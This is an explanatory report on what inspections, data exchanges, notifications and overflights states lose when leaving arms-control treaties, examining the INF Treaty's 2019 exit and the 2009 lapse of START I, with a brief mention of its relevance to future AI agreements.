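# Lost inspections, data exchanges and overflights: what states give up when they leave security treaties

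## What security treaties let states see, and how to count the loss

Security treaties are agreements in which states limit their weapons, open their forces to one another's view, or both. Many of them let a member send inspectors to another member's bases, receive lists of its weapons, or fly over its territory with cameras. In this report, "access" means a treaty right to see another member's forces or facilities. A state that withdraws from a treaty or suspends its part in it (the "leaver") usually loses access, and opponents of leaving often cite this loss as one of the main harms. It is not obvious whether it is the main material harm, or whether it falls on the leaver or on others.

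The evidence comes from six agreements. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. START I (1991) and New START (2010) capped the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty limited tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe, and the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 allowed observation flights. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave international inspectors wide access to Iranian nuclear sites. What happened when states left these agreements is relevant to proposed agreements about AI, whose members would need to see into each other's data centres and laboratories.

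### Four kinds of access at one missile base

States watch each other with or without a treaty. They do this with national technical means, which are their own satellites, radars and other sensors, operated without the other state's help. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for the US Congress, treats these as the foundation of monitoring and verification. The arms treaties of the 1970s relied on them almost entirely, and from 1972 on, Washington and Moscow promised not to interfere with them. Neither government ever defined "national technical means" in a treaty, as Gleason and Riesbeck explain in a 2020 paper for the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit adviser to the US government. The vagueness protected secret methods and kept a would-be cheat unsure of what the other side could detect.

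Treaty access can reveal what satellite photographs miss. Suppose a state called Belmark keeps 30 truck-mounted long-range missiles at a base called Tarn, mostly inside shelters. Satellite photographs taken by its rival, Arden, show roads, fences, shelters and any trucks that are outside, but not how many shelters are full or how many warheads each missile carries. A treaty ban on concealment would not necessarily reveal this. According to the US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010), New START's ban did not apply to concealment at missile bases or to shelters for the weapons.

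Twice a year Belmark sends Arden a data exchange, a scheduled declaration of the numbers, types and locations of its weapons. The entry for Tarn lists 30 missiles, each with its own serial number, so Arden knows what the shelters there are supposed to contain. Belmark could lie, but it would have to make a false written claim about a particular missile at a particular place, which would give Arden something to check.

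Between declarations, states send notifications, each reporting a single event. Belmark, for example, notifies Arden before a new missile leaves its factory for Tarn. Under New START the warning time was 48 hours, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that this let American satellites and other sensors observe the departure. Without notice, departures are hard to spot. Before START I, American satellites could not watch Soviet missile plants around the clock, and analysts had trouble telling a vehicle with a missile inside from one without. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 1,700 notifications in New START's first 11 months.

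An on-site inspection is a visit by another state's or an agency's inspectors to a declared facility. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, described the steps in *New START* (2010), and this is how they would work at Tarn. Arden's team lands at an agreed airport and has four hours to name the base it wants to see. Once it names Tarn, Belmark has an hour to stop any missile from leaving. When the team arrives, it gets a briefing that includes the number of warheads on each deployed missile there. It then picks one missile and keeps it in sight while Belmark's crew prepares it. Each warhead has its own cover, which hides its design but lets the inspectors count the warheads, something satellites cannot do. The inspectors can also read the serial number, and if Belmark says an object on the front end is not a warhead, they can hold a radiation detector to it.

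Suppose that both states have also joined a separate treaty like Open Skies, which allows overflights. An overflight is an agreed flight over another state's territory by an unarmed aircraft with inspected cameras. Members of Open Skies could request one at 72 hours' notice, and every member could have the pictures. Good Authority's *The U.S. plans to withdraw from the Open Skies treaty* (2020) says that the cameras were probably inferior to those on American spy satellites. But they produced shareable evidence, which is information that a government can show to allies or the public without revealing secret sources. An overflight would add little at Tarn, where three days is plenty of time to shut the shelter doors, but it would add more over a field full of tanks.

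The data exchange, inspections and satellites check one another. If Belmark hides a 31st missile at Tarn, an inspector who finds it will see that its serial number is not on the list. If Belmark keeps the missile elsewhere, it needs a secret base, and a single satellite picture of a missile outside any declared site is evidence of a violation. Inspections can also expose missiles carrying extra warheads. Suppose Belmark has overloaded one missile in ten across its whole force. Inspecting one missile at random has a 10 per cent chance of exposing this. Ten such inspections, the most that New START allowed in a year at bases with deployed weapons, have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and two years of inspections about 88 per cent. Ten inspections a year cannot count every warhead in a force, and were not meant to, but they make cheating risky.

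Two accounts of what an inspection is worth by itself differ in emphasis but are compatible. Gottemoeller, who was asking the Senate to approve her treaty, wrote that "there is no substitute for on-site inspections." The Congressional Research Service describes the START I inspections as a way to confirm what satellites and declarations had already supplied, though it adds that inspectors also learned a good deal that was useful. A declaration that nobody can check is worth much less than one that an inspector may test next week, so a state that loses inspections also loses part of the value of the data it still receives. *New START Verification* (Thielmann 2010) notes that START I's negotiators deliberately built in some overlap between sources of information, so that no single failure would leave a side blind.

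### Withdrawal, suspension and expiry

Access can end in three ways. A state can withdraw under the treaty's exit clause, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. It can suspend the treaty, which means it stops performing its obligations but formally remains a party, as Russia did first with the CFE Treaty and then, in 2023, with New START. Or the treaty can expire, as START I did on 5 December 2009 and New START did on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that discussions of informally keeping New START's limits left open whether any verification would accompany them.

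Much of the access commonly listed as lost through treaty exit in fact ended because its term ran out. INF inspections, for example, ended in 2001, 18 years before the exit. Commentary tends to blur this distinction. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, for instance, groups the INF, Open Skies and CFE treaties as "previously abandoned", which is a fair description of the treaties but a poor guide to lost access. An assessment of each case therefore has to begin by establishing what ended the access and how long it would otherwise have lasted. A state that leaves three years before a treaty's final day gives up three years of inspections, plus whatever chance there was of an extension.

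### What the leaver hides

Access is reciprocal in most of these treaties, so a state that leaves one also stops the others from seeing its own forces. Senator Jon Kyl said in November 2009, just before START I expired, that the United States would lose a significant source of information about Russian nuclear forces and that Russia would lose information about American ones. In the first 11 months of New START, American teams carried out 16 inspections in Russia, and Russian teams carried out 17 in the United States.

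The same number of inspections or data exchanges can burden one side more than the other. Thielmann observed that Moscow has traditionally been far warier of intrusive inspection than Washington. Russia also objected to sharing telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight, because it was testing new missiles while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones. For a state in that position, one attraction of leaving a treaty is that it can reveal less about its own forces.

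*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why states rarely agree to inspections, even though arms races are expensive and a state can prove that it is not arming by letting its rival look around. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. The transparency needed for verification can therefore expose a state to attack, and when it does, no agreement is possible.

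In their model, state A monitors and state B might secretly arm. (Arden and Belmark will do.) An attempt to arm costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when B is open to monitoring than when B is closed. B resists the temptation only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

where *δ* discounts the future, *S* is the surplus that the deal creates, *W* is what B could get from a conflict once newly armed, and *V* is what B gets as punishment. The left side is the reward that B stands to lose, times the chance that A finds out. The right side is what B gains by cheating. Better monitoring raises the left side, so there is a minimum *τ* below which A cannot trust the deal. But openness also improves A's prospects in a war or an arms race. Past some maximum *τ*, A would do better to exploit what it has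 learned than to keep its word. If the minimum lies above the maximum, there is no deal to be had.

Their most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors until the invasion of 2003. The worst disputes concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and keeping him alive. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the next request would endanger the regime. The recordings are unusually direct evidence of motive, but the case is extreme because Washington was trying to overthrow him. Britain between the world wars is closer to ordinary diplomacy. It resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it did not want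 France to find out. Limits on battleships went ahead in the same years because battleships are hard to hide in a shipyard, so no inspection was necessary.

Most of these examples involve agreements that states refused. When a treaty is in force, both sides have already considered what it would expose and accepted it, usually after limiting the access. Thielmann gives the example of mobile missiles, which survive a war only if the enemy cannot find them. Treaty rules let the other side verify their number without routinely tracking where they are. Secrecy should therefore be worth a great deal to a state leaving a treaty only if something has changed since it signed, such as a war or a new weapon.

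Hiding can also backfire. In Thielmann's account of military planning, planners who lack verification drift towards worst-case estimates and ask for bigger budgets. A state that refuses inspections may therefore find its rival arming against missiles that do not exist, and its own public statements will not reassure that rival. This casts doubt on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that a state will reveal anything that helps it, with or without a treaty, so that monitoring can only expose what hurts it.

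### Counting the loss

A state's net loss from leaving a treaty is the information that treaty access would have provided, minus what substitutes supply, minus what the state gains by hiding its own forces. Substitutes are other sources of the same information, such as satellites, commercial imagery or an ally's data.

Suppose Arden leaves the missile treaty. It loses access that would have shown it the serial numbers at Tarn, the warheads on each missile and the movements in and out. Arden's satellites still provide a fair estimate of the trucks and some of the movements, so its loss excludes that information but includes the warhead counts. Any benefit Arden gets from keeping Belmark's inspectors out is also subtracted. If Arden plans to load extra warheads on its missiles, that benefit may exceed the loss, making the net loss negative. If it has no such plan, and its newspapers report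 most of what the inspectors would have seen anyway, it gains almost nothing and has mostly just lost information about Belmark. Belmark also loses its view of Arden, although it did not choose to end the access.

These quantities have no common unit, so adding them gives a direction and a rough size at best. The term for substitutes is the most disputed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for such treaties, says New START's cooperative measures provided essential information that was unavailable by other means. Gleason and Riesbeck expected commercial imagery to supplement American spy satellites but not to replace them, and they pointed out that a satellite being used to watch Russian missiles is unavailable to watch China or North Korea. They also noted that the bans on interference and on concealment at test ranges would lapse with the treaty, weakening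 the substitute when a state needs it most. The case for substitutes is stronger for telemetry, since Thielmann judged that the tapes mostly refined what American radars and infrared sensors had already picked up.

The Congressional Research Service expected the START I data to stay useful as long as the same weapons remained in service, so a state that leaves a treaty may hardly notice the loss in the first year. The loss grows as new weapons replace the ones on the old lists. A long gap also breaks continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of a facility or stock. If Arden's inspectors return to Tarn after five years and count 34 missiles, they still cannot tell how many others Belmark built while they were away.

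Four questions turn the accounting into something that one can ask of each treaty.

1. Did the exit end the access? If the access had already expired, the leaver lost nothing by leaving, however valuable the inspections once were.
2. What replaced it? The answer depends on who is asking, since a state with spy satellites has substitutes that a small ally lacks.
3. Who else lost? The other side did, nearly always, and under a treaty with dozens of members so may states that had no part in the quarrel.
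4. What did the leaver gain by closing itself off? Governments seldom admit to this one, so the evidence has to come from what they had complained about beforehand and what they did with their forces afterwards.

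## The INF Treaty: inspections that ended 18 years before the exit

When the United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019, no American inspector had visited a Russian site under it for 18 years. Because the United States gave up almost no access by leaving, the case can serve as a control for the other five. It also bears on the value of inspections, because the treaty ended in a dispute over a missile that American intelligence had found without them.

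Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The ban covered ballistic missiles, which follow a predictable arc, and cruise missiles, which fly like pilotless aircraft and can change course. By May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846.

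### Five kinds of inspection

Scott Ritter, one of the first American inspectors to arrive in the Soviet Union, lists five kinds of inspection under the treaty in *A Nuclear Weapons Treaty Died Today*. Baseline inspections came first. Over 90 days, teams visited the 133 declared Soviet facilities and 31 American ones to check the numbers in the initial data exchange. Elimination inspectors watched the destruction of missiles and launchers. Close-out inspections confirmed that a base or depot had got rid of its missiles and stopped all related work.

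Short-notice inspections checked for continued compliance. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts online, a team of up to ten people flew to an agreed airport and named the site it wanted to see. The hosts had nine hours to get the team there. The team then had 24 hours to inspect the site, and could patrol the perimeter and check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.

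Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The U.S. State Department's *State Department on 1987 INF Missile Treaty* (2001) gives totals, for inspections of all kinds, of 851 by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors. Short-notice visits therefore made up at most about 22 percent of the American total. Much of the rest involved counting and destroying the old missiles, of which the Soviet Union had more than twice as many as the United States.

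The fifth kind was round-the-clock monitoring at factory gates. According to Ritter, it entered the treaty at the last moment. In November 1987 the Soviets disclosed that the second stage of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile the treaty allowed, was nearly identical to that of the SS-20, which the treaty banned. The factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, made the SS-25 and had made the SS-20, so a banned missile could have left the plant disguised as a legal one. The United States won the right to keep up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union could keep the same number at Magna, Utah, where a plant had produced the Pershing II missile.

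All large shipments had to leave through one gate, and sensors covered any other exits. Before a shipment reached the gate, the hosts declared whether it was big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile or its longest stage. The inspectors could weigh and measure the vehicle, and if it was too small or too light, they let it go. If it carried a permitted missile, they could measure the canister and take an X-ray-like image of the contents. They could look inside a canister eight times a year.

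The daily work was less high-tech than one would expect from the rules. An official history, also on the Federation of American Scientists site, reports that 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the Magna plant each week. At first, the Soviet team used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check the large loads for anything bigger than a Pershing II's first stage (3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across). At Votkinsk, Ritter and his colleagues started with clipboards and soon gave up on the rail scales, which were too hard to maintain. The imaging machine was not ready until February 1990, and it scanned its first missiles only after a diplomatic row over how to use it.

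### The 13-year limit

The treaty had no end date, but most of its inspection rights were temporary. Article XI allowed short-notice inspections and gate monitoring for 13 years after entry into force, covering the three years of destroying missiles and ten years of checking afterwards (*INF Treaty Text*, 1987, a copy from the non-profit NTI). These rights therefore expired at midnight on 31 May 2001.

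Nobody seems to have treated the end of inspections as a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* reports that the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed in December 2000 on how to end the gate monitoring. A US official said at the time that satellites and other "data collection" would continue to verify compliance. Russian inspectors left Magna, but American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under START I.

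After inspections ended, the parties still had to send each other a data update every six months, as well as notifications. Because every declared missile was gone, they had little to report except upcoming launches of certain research rockets, which required ten days' warning. Neither side could interfere with the other's satellites or hide banned missiles from them. Either side could also call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for complaints.

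In 2019 the United States gave up the treaty's data updates, its ban on interfering with satellites and its commission, which together provided little access. A state secretly building a banned missile will not list it in a data update. New START, which was still in force, also banned interference with satellites. The commission had met in November 2016 and December 2017 to discuss the disputed Russian missile, but Russia had denied everything. *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, records no progress at the first meeting and the same denials at the second.

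Russia lost the same few rights. The United States gained no secrecy by leaving, because there were no longer any Russian inspectors at Magna. Leaving did have a large consequence, since it ended the ban on the missiles themselves, but that ban was a limit on weapons rather than a right of access.

### How American intelligence found the 9M729

The disputed missile was the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. The fullest official account of its discovery is *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, the text of a November 2018 press briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Coats, who then oversaw the US intelligence agencies, said Russia had probably begun developing the missile by the mid-2000s. Russia started flight tests late in that decade and finished them by 2015.

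Russia exploited an exception in the treaty to run the tests. A state could test a missile of any range from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. Coats said that Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance from a truck. Russia was testing permitted cruise missiles at the same site, and Coats thought it had probably counted on them as cover.

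To detect this, analysts had to establish that both sets of tests used the same missile. Coats did not say how, but INF inspections cannot have provided the evidence, because the tests began years after the last inspection. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States knew enough to give Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and Russia's own designation for the launcher's chassis.

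They were not quick, though. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that date the first suspicious activity to 2008. The Obama administration raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and formally accused Russia in July 2014. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) says that Washington approached Moscow once it was clear that the missile was ground-launched, which would account for part of the delay.

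Secret sources also made the accusation hard to prove in public. Russia denied the charge and, according to Coats, kept asking for more information to learn how the Americans had caught it. Coats made his statement more than four years after the formal accusation, and The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) called it the most detailed American description of the violation so far. Allies received classified briefings, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits with winning NATO's support for ending the treaty. NATO's *The INF Treaty* (2019) endorsed the American finding.

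### Russia's offer to display the missile

At a meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly a banned distance. In return, it wanted the United States to show that missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Washington refused and said Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment.

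Eight days later, Russia held a display anyway at a military park near Moscow. Foreign attachés and journalists saw a launcher and the missile's canister. Russian officers said the 9M729 was longer than an older, permitted missile because it had a bigger warhead and a new guidance system, and that its range was 480 kilometres. American and NATO officials stayed away. Interfax's *U.S. refused to attend briefing on 9M729 missile* quotes Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, as saying the United States had also turned down a separate, confidential demonstration.

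*US Rejects Russia's 'Proof' of Compliance With Arms Treaty* (Pentchoukov, 2019) reports that Andrea Thompson, the US under secretary of state for arms control, gave the American reasons the next day. She said that a stationary missile cannot show how far it flies, and that Russia would have controlled the result of a test flight by choosing the missile and the fuel. She added that Washington had proposed a verifiable test of its own, but gave no details.

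Her technical point is strong because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly before running out of fuel. A host can always make a missile fly a shorter distance by filling the tank halfway or choosing a wasteful route. A short flight is therefore very weak evidence that a missile complies with the treaty, though a single long flight can be strong evidence that it doesn't.

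An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) had argued that an exhibition could break the deadlock. It cited the precedent of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union held exhibition tests in Nevada and Kazakhstan, agreed on extra verification measures, and ratified the treaty in 1990. But both governments wanted that limit to take effect and were working out how to verify it, whereas in 2019 the United States was accusing Russia of having violated the INF Treaty for years.

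A closer examination might still have narrowed the dispute. The Congressional Research Service notes that a missile's weight and fuel capacity help in estimating its range. If American engineers had been allowed to take a 9M729 apart and measure its fuel tank, they would have learned far more than they could from a canister displayed in a park. There is no public sign that Russia offered this. By then Washington wanted the missile destroyed and was no longer trying to resolve doubts about it.

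Later evidence supports the American side. In Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), a Ukrainian official says Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August that year. One reportedly flew 1,200 kilometres, two and a half times the range Russia had claimed.

### Would inspectors have found it sooner?

Even if the 13-year limit had not existed and American teams had still been visiting Russia in 2008, the rules make it doubtful that they would have caught the 9M729 early.

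Monitoring the factory gates at Votkinsk was a poor way to detect the 9M729. The monitors were looking for the SS-20, whose first stage alone weighed more than 26 tonnes. The only Soviet cruise missile on the treaty's lists weighed 2.4 tonnes in its canister, so a missile like it could have left through the gate without an inspection. There is also no indication that Votkinsk made the 9M729, which came from a different design bureau, Novator. Short-notice inspections would not have helped, because they excluded missile factories. *Shorter-Range Missiles, Launchers of Such Missiles and Support Equipment*, the Federation of American Scientists' partial copy of the treaty's site list, shows a launcher plant and a depot for the older cruise missile, but no factory for the missile itself.

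Kapustin Yar, the test range in southern Russia where the flights took place, is a better candidate. It was on the treaty's list, so inspectors could have gone there at short notice. But they could have inspected only the area within the boundaries declared in 1987, and a launch site for research rockets there was exempt. The final quota was ten visits a year of 24 hours each, so even if inspectors had used every visit on Kapustin Yar, they would have been present for only about ten days a year.

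Suppose inspectors had arrived on the right day and found a 9M729 in its canister. If Russia had declared the missile a type outside the treaty, as it later did, the inspectors could have measured the canister and held a radiation detector to it, but they could not have opened it. They might have gained a useful lead about an unfamiliar missile, but proof of its range would still have had to come from tracking its flights.

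Inspections would probably have helped more by providing evidence that could be shared. Under the protocol, Russian escorts had to photograph an object or building if the inspectors could not resolve a question about it, and both sides kept copies. Inspectors could disclose what they had seen if their own government agreed. According to Coats, Russia did not acknowledge that the new missile existed until the United States published its name in late 2017, four years after first raising the issue. A photograph taken by a Russian officer would have made the missile's existence harder to deny. But the right to request such photographs expired in 2001, and staying in the treaty in 2019 would not have restored it.

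## The lapse of START I in 2009 and what US intelligence said it lost

The last American inspectors left Votkinsk on 4 December 2009, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009). START I expired the next day at the end of its 15-year term, without any party having withdrawn. No successor was ready, so the United States and Russia lost nearly all their access to each other's long-range nuclear forces at once.

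New START entered into force on 5 February 2011, 14 months after START I lapsed, and notifications resumed immediately. But the first data exchange was not due for another 45 days, and inspections could not begin for 60, according to a State Department fact sheet reprinted in Defence IQ's *Arms Control and International Security*. As a result, the United States and Russia could not inspect each other's missile bases for about 16 months.

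### What stopped

START I allowed up to 28 inspections a year, according to *New START Treaty* (2010), a speech Dianne Feinstein gave to the Senate as chairman of its intelligence committee. The inspections stopped when the treaty lapsed, as did the regular data exchanges and notifications.

The two countries also stopped sharing telemetry. After each missile test, they had given each other the flight data and the information needed to interpret it, and they had promised not to jam or encrypt the signal, as Collina explains in *START Stalls; Talks Continue*. Analysts used the data to work out how many warheads a missile could carry. This mattered because START I assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and counted every missile of that type as carrying that many, regardless of how many it actually carried.

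The resident inspectors at Votkinsk also left their post at the factory gate, where they had been recording the serial numbers of new missiles. Some people doubted that this work was worth much. Senator Jon Kyl had an article by the journalist Elaine Grossman printed in the Congressional Record with his speech *NSWG Travel* (2009). In it, a former inspector recalled going months without inspecting a missile, and a retired nuclear-weapons officer said that if Russia wanted to cheat, it would build its missiles somewhere else.

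A senior Republican aide told The Washington Times (2009) that Russia could deploy hundreds of missiles once the monitors had gone. This was very unlikely in the 14-month gap that followed. Another article in Kyl's collection put Russia's planned production at 30 missiles a year, or about 35 over the gap, so building hundreds would have required Russia to multiply its output several times without American satellites noticing. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told the newspaper that inspections, data exchanges and intelligence could also reveal how many missiles Russia was making. He was right in principle, but the inspections and data exchanges ended on the same day as the monitoring.

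The expiry also made satellite monitoring less effective. Under START I, each side could ask the other to park its heavy bombers or mobile launchers in the open for six hours so that satellites could count them. That right ended, as did the treaty's ban on interfering with satellites, although the INF Treaty still had a similar ban.

When START I lapsed, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 also lost its verification. It required each country to cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 2012, but relied on START I to verify the cuts. Pikayev wrote in *START Follow on Treaty* (2010) that the Moscow Treaty then became a binding declaration that nobody could verify.

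### Why there was no bridge

Some senators foresaw this problem in 2002, while considering the Moscow Treaty. Donald Rumsfeld, then the defence secretary, told them there was "plenty of time" to sort it out before 2009. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said the two countries could extend START I's provisions if they needed to. Both remarks appear in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 2010 report recommending New START, *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation*.

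The parties to START I could have extended it for five years, but they met in November 2008 to consider this and reached no agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* explains that neither the United States nor Russia wanted the whole treaty to continue, because parts of it had begun to interfere with their military programmes. For example, an American bomber converted to carry only conventional weapons still counted against the nuclear limits. Russia's new mobile missile, the RS-24, carried several warheads. Critics said it was a modified single-warhead missile, which would have made its deployment a violation, but Russia said it was a new type.

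A State Department official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *START Decision Put Off to 2009* said the Bush administration thought it would be hard to "cherry-pick" parts of the treaty, such as the inspections and data exchanges, and get the other members to agree. Those members included Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had inherited Soviet weapons. The administration preferred an informal arrangement, perhaps with voluntary data exchanges and visits, while Russia wanted a binding treaty. Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008 then froze the talks for several months.

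In April 2009, Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev told their negotiators to start on a new treaty. In July they agreed on ranges for the number of weapons but left most of the work on verification for later. By November it was clear that the new treaty would not be ready before START I expired. Senator Jon Kyl thought a five-year extension would have served the United States well, and said that the failure to plan for a gap between the treaties bordered on malpractice. An American official said that the two sides needed a bridging agreement, but a Russian spokesman replied that his delegation was working on a new treaty and not on "some interim documents".

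Negotiators spent several weeks trying to write a binding interim agreement but failed. On 4 December, the US and Russian presidents instead promised to keep working together "in the spirit" of START I. Obama administration officials told The Washington Times (2009) that this promise did not make the treaty's terms binding.

International law seems to have left room for a temporary arrangement. Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START I, said that autumn that he could think of four or five legitimate ways to bridge the gap, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A more likely obstacle than the law was that any such arrangement would have consisted almost entirely of verification measures, which the two sides were arguing about. Telemetry was the main dispute because, as Thielmann said, Russia was the side testing new missiles. Russia also considered the monitoring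 at Votkinsk unequal, since no American factory was making comparable missiles for Russians to monitor. In late December Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, suggested that Russia would share data on its offensive weapons if the United States shared data on its missile defences. Washington rejected the idea the same day.

Some Russians thought their country would be safer with no verification at all. Pikayev reports an argument that transparency helps the stronger side aim its weapons, so the weaker side's forces are more likely to survive if they stay hidden. Anyone who accepted this argument would have seen the gap in verification as a benefit. Coe and Vaynman describe the same trade-off.

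Yet Russia did not rush to exploit the lapse. Russian media had expected the first RS-24s to enter service in December 2009, when no treaty would prevent it, but the defence ministry announced no such deployment. Pikayev thought this might have been for economic or technical reasons, or because the Kremlin did not want to complicate the talks. If the talks were the reason, the gap is only a mild test of what happens when states lose access, because both sides expected a new treaty and so had a reason to show restraint. A state that leaves a treaty in anger cannot expect the same restraint from the other side.

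### What the intelligence officials said

In June 2010 the American intelligence agencies finished a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement, on how well they could monitor compliance with New START's limits. It did not assess the damage done by the gap after START I lapsed. The estimate was secret, so the public knew its contents mainly through senators who had read it.

Feinstein concluded from the estimate and her committee's review that the agencies could monitor Russia effectively under New START. She also concluded that the treaty would improve their collection and analysis beyond what they needed to check compliance, and that rejecting it would have bad consequences, including for cooperation with Russia on Iran and Afghanistan. She said that none of the senior intelligence officials who testified had questioned the estimate's judgements, and that the committee had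 sent the agencies more than 70 follow-up questions.

Feinstein's confidence that the agencies could monitor the treaty "effectively" involves a political judgement as well as a technical one. *The New START Treaty*, the State Department's testimony, distinguishes between the two. Intelligence agencies estimate how likely they are to detect a given activity. Policymakers then combine that estimate with legal interpretation and other information to decide whether a treaty is verifiable. Two people can therefore read the same estimate and disagree about the treaty, as Feinstein and the vice chairman of her committee did.

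Feinstein's most quoted remark came on 15 December 2010, a year after START I expired, when she said the United States had "essentially gone black" on the monitoring, inspections, data exchanges, telemetry and notifications that the treaty had allowed. The phrase referred to treaty access, and the United States was still watching Russia with its own satellites and radars. She also said the United States had less insight into any new weapons Russia might be fielding, but she did not identify a weapon or a movement that analysts had missed.

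Asked about ratifying New START in November 2010, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that from an intelligence perspective alone, "We're better off with it." This is good evidence that the agencies valued the access, but it doesn't show how much, because he could have given the same answer if the treaty helped only a little.

General Kevin Chilton led US Strategic Command, which operates the country's nuclear forces, and used intelligence on Russia to plan how many weapons he needed. He said that without New START, the United States would "rapidly lose insight" into Russian forces and would have to plan for the worst case. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that planners would have to guess at Russia's forces or estimate them from satellites and other national technical means. An underestimate would make the country less safe, and an overestimate would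 lead it to pay for weapons it did not need.

Past experience gives this warning some support. The committee reported that inspections under the INF Treaty and START I showed some earlier American estimates of Soviet weapons production to have been inflated. It also acknowledged that the end of the Cold War changed both Russian forces and American perceptions of them, so inspections were only partly responsible for the revised estimates.

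It is less clear how quickly American knowledge would decay. Chilton said "rapidly", while Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, said in September 2010 that it would "substantially erode over time", according to The Moscow Times. Her description fits the circumstances better, because Russia was building new missiles slowly and most of what the inspectors had last seen in 2009 was probably still there in 2010.

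Most of these statements were part of a campaign to get New START through the Senate, where it needed 67 votes, and the speakers all had a reason to make the gap sound serious. Gottemoeller had negotiated the treaty, Clapper and Chilton worked for the administration that had signed it, and Feinstein was urging her colleagues to vote for it.

A year earlier, though, the incentives had been reversed. When START I was about to expire, Republicans were accusing the Obama administration of letting valuable access lapse, and people sympathetic to the administration were playing down the loss. One US official told The Washington Times that the government had "a pretty good idea" of where Russia's missile programme was heading. Kimball said that the world would not end on 5 December. By late 2010 supporters of New START were stressing the loss, while many Republicans were in no hurry to vote. Each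 side emphasised the lost access when it suited them, which is a good reason to distrust their estimates of its size. But it is easier to believe that the loss was real, because people on both sides had treated it as real at some point.

### Satellites over Russia instead of Afghanistan

The clearest practical consequence in the public record concerns satellites. In November 2010, The Washington Times (2010) reported that intelligence agencies were telling Congress that without a treaty they would have to point more spy satellites at Russia, including some that could otherwise support American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. An intelligence official told the newspaper that inspections would free resources for other targets.

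A state that replaces lost inspections with satellites it already owns may have to take those satellites away from other work. The satellites most in demand fly about 300 miles up and take very detailed pictures, and there were never enough of them. Daniel Gallington, a former arms-control negotiator, described committees that met to divide the satellites' time among military commanders and analysts who all wanted more. Replacing the access lost with START I might therefore have left a patrol in Afghanistan with fewer pictures of the road ahead.

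The report describes what the agencies expected to need if the gap between treaties continued. It does not establish how many satellites they had already moved, or whether any military operation had suffered. John Noonan, a former missile-launch officer with experience of START inspections, doubted that the agencies had reassigned all the systems that watched Russia during the Cold War. He said inspections were useful but were one source of information among others.

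Paula DeSutter, who was in charge of treaty verification at the State Department from 2002 to 2009, objected more strongly, saying that the United States needed more satellites with or without New START. In her view, American satellite capabilities had declined, the agencies had given Russia a lower priority as they turned to terrorism and the wars, and New START's eighteen short inspections a year could not make up for this.

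If DeSutter was right, the United States should have paid for much of the better satellite coverage anyway, and supporters of the treaty could count only the extra coverage needed without inspections as a cost of losing access. Her argument does not reduce that extra cost to zero, because a country short of satellites has more reason to want notifications that show where to point them.

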